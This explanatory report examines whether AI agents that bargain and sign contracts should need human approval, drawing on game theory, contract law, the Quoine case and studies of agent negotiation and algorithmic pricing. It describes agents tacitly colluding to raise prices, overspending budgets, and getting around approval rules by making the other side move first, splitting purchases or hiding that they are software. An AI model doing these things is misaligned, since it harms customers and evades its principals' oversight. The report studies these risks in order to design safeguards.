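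*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) generalises this to any agents that choose purely by expected consequences and don't care whether someone's earlier bad behaviour caused the situation. Such agents give in to credible threats, so whoever commits first can largely control the others. All of them would gain if everyone learned more before committing, but each does better by committing early, when it knows less. Kokotajlo imagines two AGIs (AI systems with general abilities at least equal to a person's) that each resolve to punish bullying. They use different formulas for a fair division, so each regards the other's reasonable demand as bullying, and when they meet years later they go to war.

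Critics can answer that people rarely make devastating threats, and that they usually avoid both bullying and giving in because either would hurt their reputation. Kokotajlo agrees that reputation is the main factor when the stakes are low, but replies that software can bind itself far more easily than a person can, by changing its code, and that some AI systems may be hard to retaliate against. He isn't certain that the problem is a big one. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed a way for superintelligent AI to avoid such races, but within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw.

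The danger seems modest for an agent buying servers, because a seller who meets a stubborn buyer can find another buyer, and both firms may want to trade again. The danger is greater when neither side can walk away and a clash would hurt both badly, as can happen in some lawsuits and cyber attacks.

Still, commitment races give the best argument for the strict rule's condition about first moves. The first commitment puts the other side under pressure, while giving way to it does less damage. If both companies needed a person's approval before insisting irrevocably, each would have more time to find out what the other had done. The argument doesn't cover every reply, though, because a reply that refuses to yield to an existing commitment produces the same disaster as two first moves made in ignorance of each other.

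Human approval would also miss commitments that a company makes in advance. In Kokotajlo's account, "first" refers more to what the agents have learned about each other than to clock time. A company that configures its agent in January never to accept less than $5,000 has already committed itself, and when the agent meets a counterparty in June, there may be no separate act of commitment for anyone to approve.

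### What binding promises make possible

A rule that made it harder for agents to commit themselves would also make useful deals harder to reach. Schelling observes that corporations have both the right to sue and the "right" to be sued. The second is valuable because a company that nobody could sue would struggle to borrow money or sign a contract, since others would have little reason to trust its promises. A supplier, for example, won't retool its factory for a custom part unless it can hold the buyer to the order.

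In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents gain from binding promises in the same way. In their game, two players cross a four-by-four board of red and blue squares, paying a chip of the matching colour for each square they enter. One player starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue, so on many boards at least one can't cross without the other's help. A player who reaches the goal scores 20 points plus 5 for each chip left over, and a player who doesn't scores nothing. Each player is told to maximise its own score and gains nothing from the other's failure.

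In the version without contracts, players could promise to pay for each other's later moves, but nothing enforced those promises. On average, players failed to make 32% of the promised payments when due, either because they chose not to or because they had run out of chips. The rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for the smaller of two Qwen models.

The researchers then let the players negotiate a contract before the first move. In one version, a separate model turned their agreement into structured data that listed who would pay for which squares. Once both players accepted it, software made the payments automatically. A player that couldn't make a promised payment scored zero for the game. In another version, the contract was the text of the negotiation, and the separate model reread it every turn to judge whether it covered the proposed move.

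Six models played against copies of themselves on 80 boards. Coded contracts raised the players' joint score from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On boards where neither player could finish alone, the kind of contract strongly affected how often both got across:

| Contract | Games in which both players finished |
|---|---|
| Coded | 79% |
| None | 61% |
| Natural language | 46% |

A vague contract did worse than no contract. Wyse and colleagues found that contracts written in code and those in natural language covered about the same number of squares, and on average neither covered quite enough. But players with a coded contract proposed 3.0 further deals per game, against 1.4 for players with a natural-language one, who tended to turn down trades on the grounds that the contract already provided what they needed.

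When one player could finish alone and the other couldn't, coded contracts raised the weaker player's score by 68% and made no significant difference to the stronger player's. A third type of contract, which let players trade points instead of payments for squares, was much less even. On 39% of these boards, only one player received any points from the other, so a binding contract evidently isn't necessarily fair.

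These are small, one-off games between copies of the same model, mostly with one run per model on each board and contract type. Models such as GPT-4.1 are also now well behind the best, and a real supplier's needs are harder to meet than those of a player that needs two blue chips. But the gain from coded contracts is substantial, and it came from software's ability to bind itself, which is the feature that worries Kokotajlo.

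Requiring human approval need not remove that gain. In the experiment, both players had to accept the coded terms before anything moved. A person could give approval at the same point, and the contract would be just as binding. Approval would delay deals, and people would wrongly refuse some contracts. Those drawbacks are tolerable for a few large deals but would make thousands of tiny ones unworkable.

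The timing of the approval matters, though. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* notes that AI assistants could make commitments that others can verify, for instance through "programme equilibrium", an idea from game theory in which programs cooperate after checking each other's code. A program that ships goods once payment arrives is easy to check, but if a manager must also agree to the shipment, the code doesn't show what the manager will decide. A company that wants its agent's promises to be believed should therefore have the manager approve each promise before the agent makes it, and give up the right to stop the agent from keeping it.

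### The advantage of having to ask

Needing someone else's approval can strengthen a negotiator's position. In Schelling's example, a board of directors authorises an agent to buy a house for $16,000 "but not a cent more" and cannot meet again for several months. If the seller knows this, he can only take $16,000 or leave it. Schelling sees the same effect in diplomacy, where American officials can hold a firmer line if Congress has fixed their position by law and won't sit again in time to change it.

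A purchasing agent may get a better price if it needs approval from a manager known to refuse anything above $16,000 than if it is free to spend $20,000. In *Strategic Ratification*, Humphreys finds that needing approval consistently helps negotiators in his model when the approvers also act strategically, including in settings where earlier models found no effect.

But the requirement can also prevent a deal. Putnam (1988) describes international negotiation as a two-level game, in which leaders bargain with each other at one table and with their own legislators, parties and interest groups at another. Each side has what he calls a "win-set", the set of agreements that the people at home would accept. A deal is possible only if the two win-sets overlap, and the smaller they are, the more likely the talks are to fail. Before the Falklands War, British and Argentine negotiators reached several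 tentative agreements that one government or the other then rejected.

If the agents on both sides of a purchase need approval, and each reviewer independently refuses 5% of good deals by mistake, almost 10% of good deals fail. Counterparties may also stop trusting an agent whose manager keeps rejecting what it has agreed to. Putnam calls this kind of broken agreement "involuntary defection", since the negotiator meant to keep the promise but couldn't. The obvious remedy is for the agent to say at the start that the terms need approval, and to ask for the manager's view before the final round.

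Putnam also notes that the people at home can only accept or reject the agreement, because any change reopens the talks. This qualifies IMDA's suggestion that reviewers should be able to edit an agent's plan. Editing works well while the plan is internal, but once the seller has agreed to terms, a manager who changes the delivery date has made a new offer.

The bargaining advantage depends on the seller believing that the manager might refuse. If the manager approves everything, the agent can't credibly use the need for approval to hold out for better terms, so careless review weakens the company's bargaining position as well as letting bad deals through. The manager also has to be hard to lobby. Schelling warns that a commitment to a third party may only move the negotiation, because the other side can bargain with the third party instead. For example, a seller's agent that can email the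 manager directly can make a persuasive case for $18,000 to the manager instead of negotiating with the company's agent.

### Getting around a rule about first moves

If only first moves need approval, an agent gains by making the other side go first. Schelling describes manoeuvring into a position from which the opponent can dislodge you only by an overt act. For example, a software supplier's agent in a quarrel over fees could cut its service to the minimum the contract allows. If the customer's agent then cancels, the supplier's agent can file a claim for damages and describe it as a response, which needs no approval. In ordinary buying, an agent could send a detailed enquiry to draw out a firm offer, then accept it. If the rule bound both sides, each would prefer to go second, and they might exchange enquiries for a long time.

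The best answer is to require approval for any high-stakes act that irreversibly commits the agent's own side, whoever started the exchange. This drops the first-move condition almost entirely, which would do little harm in commerce. A drafter worried about emergencies could still exempt replies that limit damage and that the agent's own side can later undo.

Splitting one large act into small ones is another way to get around the rule. Schelling notes that if a threatened punishment comes only in one large size, its target can proceed in steps too small to trigger it. A limit on the running total handles simple cases, but some small steps matter because of what they lead to. An agent might pay $4,000 for a non-refundable site survey that is useful only if the company then buys a $60,000 cooling system from the same firm. By the time the total reaches the threshold, refusing the purchase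 would mean writing off the survey.

An agent should therefore ask for approval at the first payment, based on the whole purchase it can foresee. Reid and colleagues suggest keeping some trigger levels secret so that agents can't game them, although they are discussing automatic limits on shared resources. A company could keep trigger levels secret from its own agents, but a legal duty has to be clear enough for people to obey it.

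A rule against splitting shouldn't discourage all small steps, because they are often the safest way to deal with a stranger. In another of Schelling's examples, two parties each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Neither wants to pay first, but if they divide the gift into many installments, neither ever risks more than one small payment. A person could approve the whole series once, with a stated total, and let the agent stop if the other side fails to pay.

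If approval is required only when the counterparty is automated, a firm can avoid triggering the requirement by hiding that its agent is software. Treating unidentified counterparties as software removes the benefit of staying silent, but a firm could still pay someone to paste its agent's messages into a chat window and answer to a human name. The buyer's agent would then have evidence that it was dealing with a person, and no duty to ask for approval. Reid and colleagues recommend a shared identity system that ties each agent to a principal whom any counterparty can verify. This would help to establish who owes the money, but not who or what wrote the messages. A more reliable rule would make the duty depend only on the company's own agent, which the company can always identify. The main drawback is extra requests for approval when the counterparty really is human.

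The last weakness is that some companies will have to ask for human approval while their rivals don't. Schelling imagines a society where some people belong to a cult that treats "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. Only members can make final offers, so they win when they bargain with everyone else. An agent that must wait an hour before committing is like a non-member when it bargains with an agent that can commit at once. It may also lose scarce goods to faster buyers. Reid and colleagues describe a related problem with shared resources, where a company whose agents hold back is soon overtaken by those whose agents don't.

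The sign-off formula gives a rough idea of how many deals a company can lose to delay before sign-off stops being worthwhile. With the careful reviewer from the first case, the limit is about 48% of approved deals if rivals take good and bad ones alike during the wait, and about 28% if they take only the good ones. So sign-off can be worthwhile even when a company loses many deals to faster rivals, but not in a market where most good offers disappear within minutes.

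A marketplace could remove the disadvantage by imposing the same delay on everyone. Reid and colleagues propose mandatory delays between an agent's decision and the resulting transaction, mainly to keep markets stable, and a person could use that time to review the deal. Where no marketplace can impose a delay, a company can approve a deal in advance. If a manager agrees on Monday to buy forty servers from a named seller for up to $17,000, the agent can accept an offer within a second on Thursday, as long as it first checks that nobody has withdrawn the approval.

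## What happens when agents sign contracts unseen?

In most of the United States, a company can let its agent close a deal with another company's agent without anyone looking at the terms, and the contract will bind both companies. The legal basis is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that almost every state has adopted. *Section 14* of the Massachusetts General Court's version allows two "electronic agents" to form a contract even if no individual "was aware of or reviewed" what they did or the terms they agreed to. Ordinary contract law then determines the terms. The drafters noted in their official comments that such programs might one day act autonomously, not just automatically.

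The UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, took the same position in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in July 2024 and published with a guide for lawmakers (UNCITRAL, 2025). A model law has no force until a country enacts it, but Article 5 would then prevent courts from refusing to enforce a contract solely because no person had reviewed it.

The strict rule would therefore forbid something that existing law deliberately allows. The two could still coexist because, according to the guide, Article 5 lets other laws limit or prohibit automated systems and lets contracts require human involvement.

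### Who pays when an agent gets it wrong?

Suppose a company's agent orders 400 servers when the company wanted 40. Under Article 7 of the Model Law, the order counts as the act of whoever used the system to place orders, unless the parties have agreed on another way to decide whose act it is. This holds even if nobody at the company expected the order. If an outside firm runs the system, the guide suggests looking at who deployed it, who controlled its settings and who benefited. Article 7 settles only whose act the order was, so whether the company must pay for all 400 servers depends on the rest of contract law.

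Article 8, which countries may leave out, lets a buyer escape some of these orders. The seller cannot rely on an order if the buyer could not reasonably have expected its agent to place it, and the seller knew, or should have known, that the buyer did not expect it. A supplier that sells a small firm 40 servers every spring should probably query an order for 40,000. An order for 60 would look normal, so the firm would have to pay. The parties can agree that Article 8 won't apply to them.

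Article 8 helps when a deal is absurd, but most bad deals aren't. It would almost certainly not have helped the company in Reid and colleagues' example, whose agent spent more than $10,000 because it missed a cut in its spending limit. The company had originally authorised $20,000, and the seller would have seen nothing odd about the deal.

Section 10 of the US act gives more protection to people who make their own mistakes. Someone who types 11 instead of 1 when ordering from a company's program can undo the order if the program gave no chance to prevent or correct the error. The customer has to report the mistake promptly, return the goods and not have benefited from them. Sellers cannot remove this right by contract, which gives online shops a good reason to show customers a page where they can check their order. But the right covers only errors made by an individual, so if the buyer's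 agent got the number wrong, the buyer would probably have to rely on the general law of mistake.

Another part of section 10 could help two companies that agree in advance on a procedure for catching errors in their messages. If only one company follows the procedure, it can avoid being bound by an error that the other would have caught by following it too. Confirming every order above $10,000 might count as such a procedure.

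Companies can also write their own rules about unexpected acts. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026), in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)*, offer draft clauses for this, prepared for the European Law Institute in collaboration with UNCITRAL. It is a working draft from May 2026 that the institute has not approved. Under one clause, neither company may challenge a contract solely because no human supervised the system that made it. Under another, each company bears the effects of what its system does, with four options for unexpected outcomes:

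- The company is not bound by an unexpected outcome.
- The company can object promptly, but is released only if the other side agrees.
- The company is not bound, but must promptly say so. It can also choose to keep the deal.
- The company is not bound if it gives prompt notice, and loses that protection if it doesn't.

Three of the four clauses depend on prompt notice, so somebody has to review what the agent did soon afterwards, even though the clauses were written for contracts that nobody reviews beforehand.

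The definition of "unexpected" matters just as much. Under one definition, an outcome is unexpected if it departs from the user's chosen settings. The company in the server example might then get out of its purchase, because it had cut the limit before its agent closed the deal. That seems hard on the seller, who could not see the buyer's settings. A seller would do better under the definition that compares the outcome with limits written into the contract.

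The draft also lets companies specify which systems may contract under their agreement, for example by listing functions the systems must have. One such function could be pausing for human approval when a contract exceeds a certain sum. Two companies that want the strict rule could therefore adopt something close to it without waiting for legislation.

### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market rate

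The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) is the best-known decision on what a court should do when two programs agree on a ridiculous price.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. It also did about 98% of the market-making there, constantly offering to buy and sell so that other users had someone to trade with. Its market-making program took prices from other exchanges. B2C2, an English company, traded on the exchange with software that one of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had designed almost alone. The software normally worked out its prices from the twenty best orders on the exchange. Boonen had given it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether for selling ether when there were too few orders, so that it could keep running. One ether was then worth about 0.04 bitcoin.

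On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed the passwords on several of its systems but forgot to update the market-making program. The program stopped receiving outside prices and placing orders, and it sent no alert because its error notifications were switched off. Over the next six days, the orders left on the exchange dwindled.

On the night of 19 April, the exchange's software calculated from the few remaining orders that two customers, a firm called Pulsar and a Mr Tomita, could no longer cover their ether loans. The software automatically placed orders in their names to buy ether at the best available price, which by then was B2C2's fallback. In thirteen trades, the two customers bought about 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin. At the usual rate, it would have cost them about 12 bitcoin. The software hadn't checked whether they could pay, and it had committed Pulsar to hand over some 3,000 bitcoin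 when Pulsar had about 13.5.

Boonen saw the trades the next morning and emailed Quoine with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". Quoine reversed the trades that day. B2C2 sued for breach of contract and won, and the Singapore Court of Appeal upheld that result four to one.

Quoine's main problem was its own terms of use, which stated that once the exchange had filled an order and notified the user, "such an action is irreversible". Quoine pointed to a risk statement on its website that allowed it to cancel trades at an "aberrant value". The majority held that this statement was never part of the contract, because Quoine had posted it without alerting users to a new term. Even if it had been, it covered only prices that the exchange's system had miscalculated, and B2C2's price was the one B2C2 had programmed. The judges also refused to read an unwritten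 right to reverse abnormal trades into the contract, because it would have contradicted the written terms.

That left the law of mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side knew it. A court can also set a contract aside if the other side did not know of the mistake but should have, and also behaved unconscionably. Here, no person on either side knew a contract was being made, so it was hard to say whose knowledge counted.

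The majority considered what the programmer knew from the time the program was written until the contract was formed. They asked whether Boonen knew, or ought to have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept his fallback price, and whether he had set it to take advantage of such a mistake. The trial judge had found that he hadn't. Boonen mainly wanted to keep the software running and protect B2C2 in unusual conditions, and he thought a trade at that price unlikely. The majority added that the two customers had been wrong about how the exchange would work, not about a term of their contracts.

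Quoine argued that the court should imagine the traders meeting on a trading floor just before the deals, where any of them would have spotted the error. The majority thought this artificial. The parties had chosen to trade through algorithms and had not bargained for a right to review the results, so the court would not give them "another last look".

Jonathan Mance dissented. He would have asked what Boonen, or someone in his position, would have thought on learning what had happened, and the answer was in Boonen's own email. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", he wrote. Mance would have let Quoine undo the trades, since the mistake was obvious and easy to correct and nobody had argued that an outsider's interests prevented it. The condition about outsiders would often be hard to meet. Before Quoine reversed the trades, B2C2's software had used nine other exchanges to sell nearly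 a third of the bitcoin.

Mance's approach gives the more sensible result for this one night, but the majority's is easier to plan around. Under the majority's approach, a company knows that a deal its software makes will normally stand, and can add price limits or a right of review if it dislikes that. Under Mance's, it can't be sure whether a judge will undo a deal because the price was too good. A price 250 times the market rate is an easy case, but a price three times the market rate in a panic might not be.

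### Would sign-off have stopped it?

A person asked to approve the purchase of ether at 10 bitcoin would have refused at once. But the strict rule might not have required approval from the right person, because of the problem with plain acceptances described earlier. B2C2's sell orders were already on the exchange when the customers' orders arrived and accepted them, so B2C2 had made the first binding move. Read literally, the rule would have required approval from B2C2, which gained 3,000 bitcoin, but not from the customers who lost them.

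Asking the customers first would also have been risky. The exchange closed their positions automatically because collateral can lose its value quickly, and a lender that waits for Mr Tomita to wake up and respond may not get its money back. A simple check that blocked any trade at more than, say, twice the last price would have prevented the loss without requiring anyone's approval.

Sign-off would also have made Quoine's legal case much stronger. If Boonen had personally approved those thirteen sales, knowing the usual rate, he could hardly have denied knowing that something had gone wrong. So a company that expects to profit from other people's errors has a reason not to look at what its agent is signing, and a duty to review would stop it from using ignorance as an excuse.

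The judgment applies less well to AI agents than to trading software. The majority stressed that both programs were deterministic, meaning the same input always gave the same output, so it made sense to ask what the programmer had intended. An AI model may settle on a price that neither its developer nor its user ever considered. If only the programmer's knowledge counts, perhaps nobody had the relevant knowledge, and the absurd deal would stand. The trial judge expected the law to develop for software that could be said to have a mind of its own. UNCITRAL considered a rule on how to establish a party's state of mind when software acts for it, but left the matter to judges.

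### How well do agents buy and bargain?

Reports that AI agents go over budget on about 10% of purchases probably trace back to *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025). In the study, nine models bargained over 50 real products, including electronics, vehicles and property. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, for a total of roughly 20,000 negotiations. The seller knew the wholesale cost. The buyer knew the retail price and had one of five budgets, from 120% of the retail price down to 80% of the wholesale cost. At the lowest budget, no sensible deal was possible, so the buyer should have walked away.

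Zhu and colleagues write that two weak models, GPT-3.5 and Qwen2.5-7B, accepted deals over budget in more than 10% of cases, but their own table gives 6.25% for GPT-3.5 and 11.76% for Qwen2.5-7B. The other models ranged from 0.36% to 4.78%. No model went over budget when its budget was at least the retail price. The 10% figure therefore describes the worst models under conditions designed to induce overspending, and is weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026.

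The other failures may be more persistent, because they involve poor judgement more than broken instructions. Some buyers with generous budgets paid more than the retail price, often because they told the seller their budget when asked and the seller then aimed for that number. Buyers also bargained less when they had more to spend. The average discount was nearly 9 percentage points smaller at the highest budget than at the lowest. Sellers sometimes agreed to prices below their own cost. Some buyers with low budgets kept haggling until the 30-round limit, long after the seller had named its lowest price.

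A weaker agent also cost its user money without breaking any rules. When bargaining against DeepSeek-R1, a strong model at the time, weaker buyers paid 1% to 2% more than DeepSeek-R1 did against a copy of itself, and weaker sellers earned 7% to 14% less.

Those agents met one at a time. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a project led by Microsoft researchers, simulated a whole market. Customers' agents searched for restaurants and building contractors, asked the businesses' agents questions, received proposals and paid. The researchers invented the customers and businesses, so they could calculate the best possible outcome. The leading models came close to it when the search tool worked ideally, but did much worse as the market grew.

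All the models also tended strongly to accept the first proposal they received, so responding quickly was worth 10 to 30 times as much to a business as offering better quality. If an approval rule makes a contractor's agent wait for a person before it sends a binding quote for a new roof, and the customer's agent takes the first quote that arrives, a careful contractor will lose the job to a worse one. A pause on the customer's side could instead give slower contractors time to answer.

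For Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees in December 2025 about what they wanted to sell and buy. Each employee got an agent with $100 to spend, and the agents traded with each other in a Slack channel for a week without anyone approving the deals. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees handed over the goods. Anthropic says it doesn't think agents should be deployed this way in the real world.

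Anthropic also ran copies of the market, without telling the employees, in which about half the agents used Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, and the rest used Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. The average price was about $20, so both differences exceed 10%. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when the seller's agent was Opus and $38 when it was Haiku.

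The employees barely noticed the difference between the models' deals, rating Opus's 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06 on average, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively didn't significantly change its results, so users couldn't make up for a weak model with tough instructions.

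These were friendly colleagues trading cheap items, and a supplier with a sales target would probably exploit a weak agent more. *When Agents Shop for You*, an April 2026 paper on AI shopping agents, cites similar evidence from several 2025 and 2026 studies, which found systematic biases in what agents buy. The biases varied by model.

### Which errors would a reviewer have seen?

A person who checks only the final terms sees a price, a product and a seller. That is enough to catch some of these errors but not others:

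| Error | Source | Visible in the final terms? |
|---|---|---|
| Paying 250 times the market rate | Singapore Court of Appeal | Yes, immediately |
| Going over budget | Zhu and colleagues | Yes |
| Paying more than the retail price | Zhu and colleagues | Yes, if the request shows the retail price |
| Selling below cost | Zhu and colleagues | Yes, if the seller's reviewer knows the cost |
| Buying a snowboard the user already owns | Anthropic | Yes, to the user |
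| Accepting the first proposal | Bansal and colleagues | Only if the request lists other offers |
| Bargaining less because the budget is large | Zhu and colleagues | No |
| Getting a worse price through a weaker model | Anthropic | Mostly not |

The best example in favor of human approval is a snowboard purchase. One employee's agent bought him exactly the model he already had. The interview had lasted less than ten minutes, so the agent knew little about him, and no price check would have caught the mistake. If the agent had asked him first, he could have rejected the purchase in about a second.

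Software can catch most of the other visible errors without a person. It can compare a price with a budget, a retail price or yesterday's market rate at any hour. People add most when they know something that nobody told the agent, such as what is in the garage.

The errors at the bottom of the table are harder to catch because the price looks fine on its own. A reviewer who sees a bike for $65 can't tell that a better agent would have bought it for $55. A better approval request would show the offers the agent turned down and the ones it never asked for, but the reviewer would then be redoing much of the shopping.

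### Does liability make companies careful enough?

A company that has to pay for its agent's mistakes already has a reason to prevent them. It can require approval for large purchases and skip it for small ones, and it knows far better than a lawmaker which of its purchases are risky. A firm that buys the same $60,000 of steel every month may sensibly decide that nobody needs to review the order. On this view, Article 7 of the Model Law achieves most of what the strict rule would, without slowing anyone down. *Quoine* fits this view quite well, since the company that lost in court had forgotten to update its own program and then promised that trades were irreversible.

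The two customers fit it less well. Quoine placed orders in their names without contacting them. If it had left the trades alone, the customers would have owed thousands of bitcoin for a mistake they had no way to see, and could only have tried to recover the money from Quoine. A company that rents its agent from a software firm is in a similar but milder position. It answers to the seller for what the agent does but may have little control over how the agent works. The Model Law leaves any claim against the software firm to other law.

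Pulsar's 13.5 bitcoin are an example of another gap in liability. A company can't lose more than it has, so a small firm whose agent can sign contracts worth fifty times its assets would bear only part of the cost of a disaster, and its suppliers and lenders would bear the rest. People also learn from liability only when they notice their losses, and Anthropic's Haiku users mostly didn't notice theirs.

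But sign-off wouldn't necessarily fill all of these gaps. It would do little for the Haiku users, who looked at their deals and thought they were fair. It would help a company that rents its agent, because the company can check a price even if it can't check the model. It would help a thinly funded firm's suppliers only if the person approving the deal cared about them, and the owner of a nearly bankrupt company may be happy to gamble. A deposit or a credit check would help those suppliers more.

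Requiring human approval therefore seems hardest to justify when both sides are solvent businesses that chose their own agents and can see what they lose. The case for it is stronger when an agent can bind someone who neither configured it nor had a chance to stop it, provided that person is the one asked to approve.

### If nobody approved the contract

A lawmaker who adopted the strict rule would still have to decide what happens when an agent breaks it. Voiding the contract would reward the company whose agent broke the rule.

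Suppose a manufacturer's agent agrees in March to buy $200,000 of copper for delivery in June, and nobody approves the deal. If the price rises by 10%, the manufacturer takes delivery and is $20,000 better off. If it falls by 10%, the manufacturer cancels because nobody approved the deal, and buys its copper elsewhere. The seller can't tell in March whether a person approved the order, so it has given the manufacturer a free option to cancel. Some companies might soon start letting their approval systems fail, or claiming that they had, so that they could back out of bad deals.

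A better rule would let the contract stand and fine the manufacturer, or give only the seller the right to cancel. That would deter unapproved deals without letting anyone out of a bad one. An exception could cover a seller who knew approval was missing, much as Article 8 does for a seller who knew the order was a surprise. Sellers would then want proof of approval before shipping anything large, and the buyer's agent would need to provide proof that it couldn't forge.

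## What does algorithmic pricing show?

A person asked to approve a trade at 250 times the market rate would refuse it. But when competing shops let software set their prices, customers can overpay even though each price looks reasonable. Economists call this tacit collusion. Sellers keep prices high without any agreement, because each expects that if it cuts prices, the others will too.

Software already sets many prices. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) cites an estimate that by 2015 algorithms helped price about a third of the top 1,600 products on Amazon. By 2018, the average product's price there reportedly changed every ten minutes.

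### How two programs stop competing

Suppose two sellers offer the same product, which costs each of them $6. A hundred customers buy one every day, and each seller can charge $10 or $9. At equal prices they split the customers evenly. If one is cheaper, it gets 90 of them. Their daily profits, with seller A's first, are:

| | B charges $10 | B charges $9 |
|---|---|---|
| **A charges $10** | $200, $200 | $40, $270 |
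| **A charges $9** | $270, $40 | $150, $150 |

If A and B competed for only one day, each would earn more by charging $9 whatever the other did, and customers would get the lower price. But they compete every day. If A cuts its price on Monday and B matches it from Tuesday on, A makes $70 more on Monday but $50 less on every later day. By Wednesday evening, A has made $570 instead of $600.

A program can learn this by trial and error. Q-learning, the method in most of the early studies, keeps a score for each price in each situation, such as "we both charged $10 yesterday". The score estimates the profit from charging that price now plus the profit that tends to follow. Learning might go like this:

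1. Both programs start by trying prices almost at random. A tries $9 while B is at $10 and earns $270, so A's score for undercutting rises.
2. B earned only $40 that day. It discovers that it earns $150 by charging $9 as well, and learns to answer a cut with a cut.
3. The next time A undercuts, several days at $150 follow the day at $270, and A's score for undercutting falls.
4. Staying at $10 keeps earning $200 a day, so its score ends up higher and both programs stay there.

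Nobody told either program to cooperate. Returning to $10 after a price war takes some luck, because a program that does so alone earns only $40. This is one reason the learning can be slow and doesn't always end in high prices.

If B would match a price cut forever, A gains from undercutting only if it values a dollar tomorrow at less than about 58 cents today, and few businesses are that impatient. Software makes undercutting even less attractive by letting B respond sooner. If B matches the cut after an hour instead of a day, A's gain before the response shrinks from $70 to about $3.

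*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) showed in simulations that Q-learning programs consistently learn to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. The programs punished price cuts for a limited time, then gradually returned to high prices. This also happened when the firms' costs or demand differed, when the number of firms changed, and when the market was less predictable.

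### Would real programs learn this?

Critics doubt that these simulations resemble real markets. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner found little evidence that companies widely use Q-learning to set prices. They also describe studies in which the collusion disappeared when the programs experimented enough or were moved to a different market from the one they were trained in. A company is unlikely to let a program lose money for months while it learns, or to keep using one that a competitor can easily exploit.

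Language models don't need the slow training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put them in the market Calvano's team used, where two firms sell similar products that cost 1 per unit to make. Ordinary competition would lead to a price of 1.47, while a monopolist owning both firms would charge 1.92.

In the main experiment, two agents running on GPT-4 set prices for 300 rounds. Each saw both firms' prices from the last 100 rounds and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for itself. Each agent had instructions to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of cooperation or of the competitor also being software.

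Fish and colleagues ran the market 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. One warned against actions that "undermine profitability", while the other said that pricing below the competitor usually increases sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's. A manager could easily write either instruction without thinking about collusion.

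The agents' notes partly explain why. Only 239 of about 88,000 sentences mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. The researchers then rewound the simulations and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent set substantially higher prices than with its original notes, so concern about price wars affects prices, although it is probably not the only cause.

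The problem persists in newer models. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the instructions that had led to the highest prices. The average price over the last 50 rounds was 1.79, and each firm earned about 22% more than it would have under ordinary competition. They later found the same tendency, to varying degrees, in Claude and Gemini models.

How a company sets up the agent can matter as much as which model it uses. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a tougher market, in which the cheapest seller gets every customer. They first paired seven standard learning programs, not including Q-learning, in all 28 possible ways, including each with a copy of itself. After 10 million rounds, 25 of the 28 markets had reached competitive prices.

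Prices near the competitive level are good for customers, but pricing programs can take a long time to reach them. Programs that learned only from their own profits needed between 100,000 and 10 million rounds. At one price change every ten minutes, even 100,000 rounds would take almost two years.

The researchers then tested language models. Some agents saw the full history of both sellers' prices and chose one price each round. They could keep prices high against copies of themselves. Other agents saw only a summary, and every 25 rounds they chose a range of prices and the probability of charging each one. Their prices moved towards competitive levels. In some markets where the two agents were configured differently, one kept its price high while the other undercut it by just enough to win the customers, and both prices stayed above cost.

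Differences between sellers may make high prices harder to sustain. According to *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), collusion weakens when one agent is less patient than the other, because the impatient one has more to gain from undercutting. But telling a model to be impatient may have little effect. When Fish and colleagues told both GPT-4 agents to prefer earlier profits, the average price fell only from 1.689 to 1.685.

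Language models can keep prices high in simulations without much training. Real markets have more sellers, new competitors and customers who shop around, so we can't tell from the simulations how often this happens in practice.

### What happened at German petrol stations?

The best-known field evidence comes from Germany, where pricing software became widely available to petrol stations in 2017. Stations there must publish their prices, so researchers have detailed data and pricing software can track every competitor.

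Assad, Clark and colleagues didn't know which stations had bought the software, so in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024) they looked for sudden changes in behaviour. Clark and Ershov explain the method in a 2023 article with the same title. Assad's team tracked how often a station changed its prices, how fast it reacted to competitors, and how it responded to oil prices and to local weather. If at least two of these four measures shifted within four weeks, they counted the station as an adopter. About 20% of stations met this test, and most of the shifts came in the summer of 2017.

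Stations that buy software may differ from those that don't, for example because they have better managers. To reduce this problem, the team predicted each station's adoption from adoption across its brand, since a brand's headquarters may help its stations pay for the software.

Adopting algorithmic pricing is estimated to have raised petrol stations' margins by about 15%. A margin is the gap between the retail price and the wholesale cost, so the price at the pump rises by a much smaller percentage. Margins rose only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, they rose only if every station adopted, and then by almost 40% compared with markets where none did. If a station's margin was 10 cents a litre, that would add nearly 4 cents.

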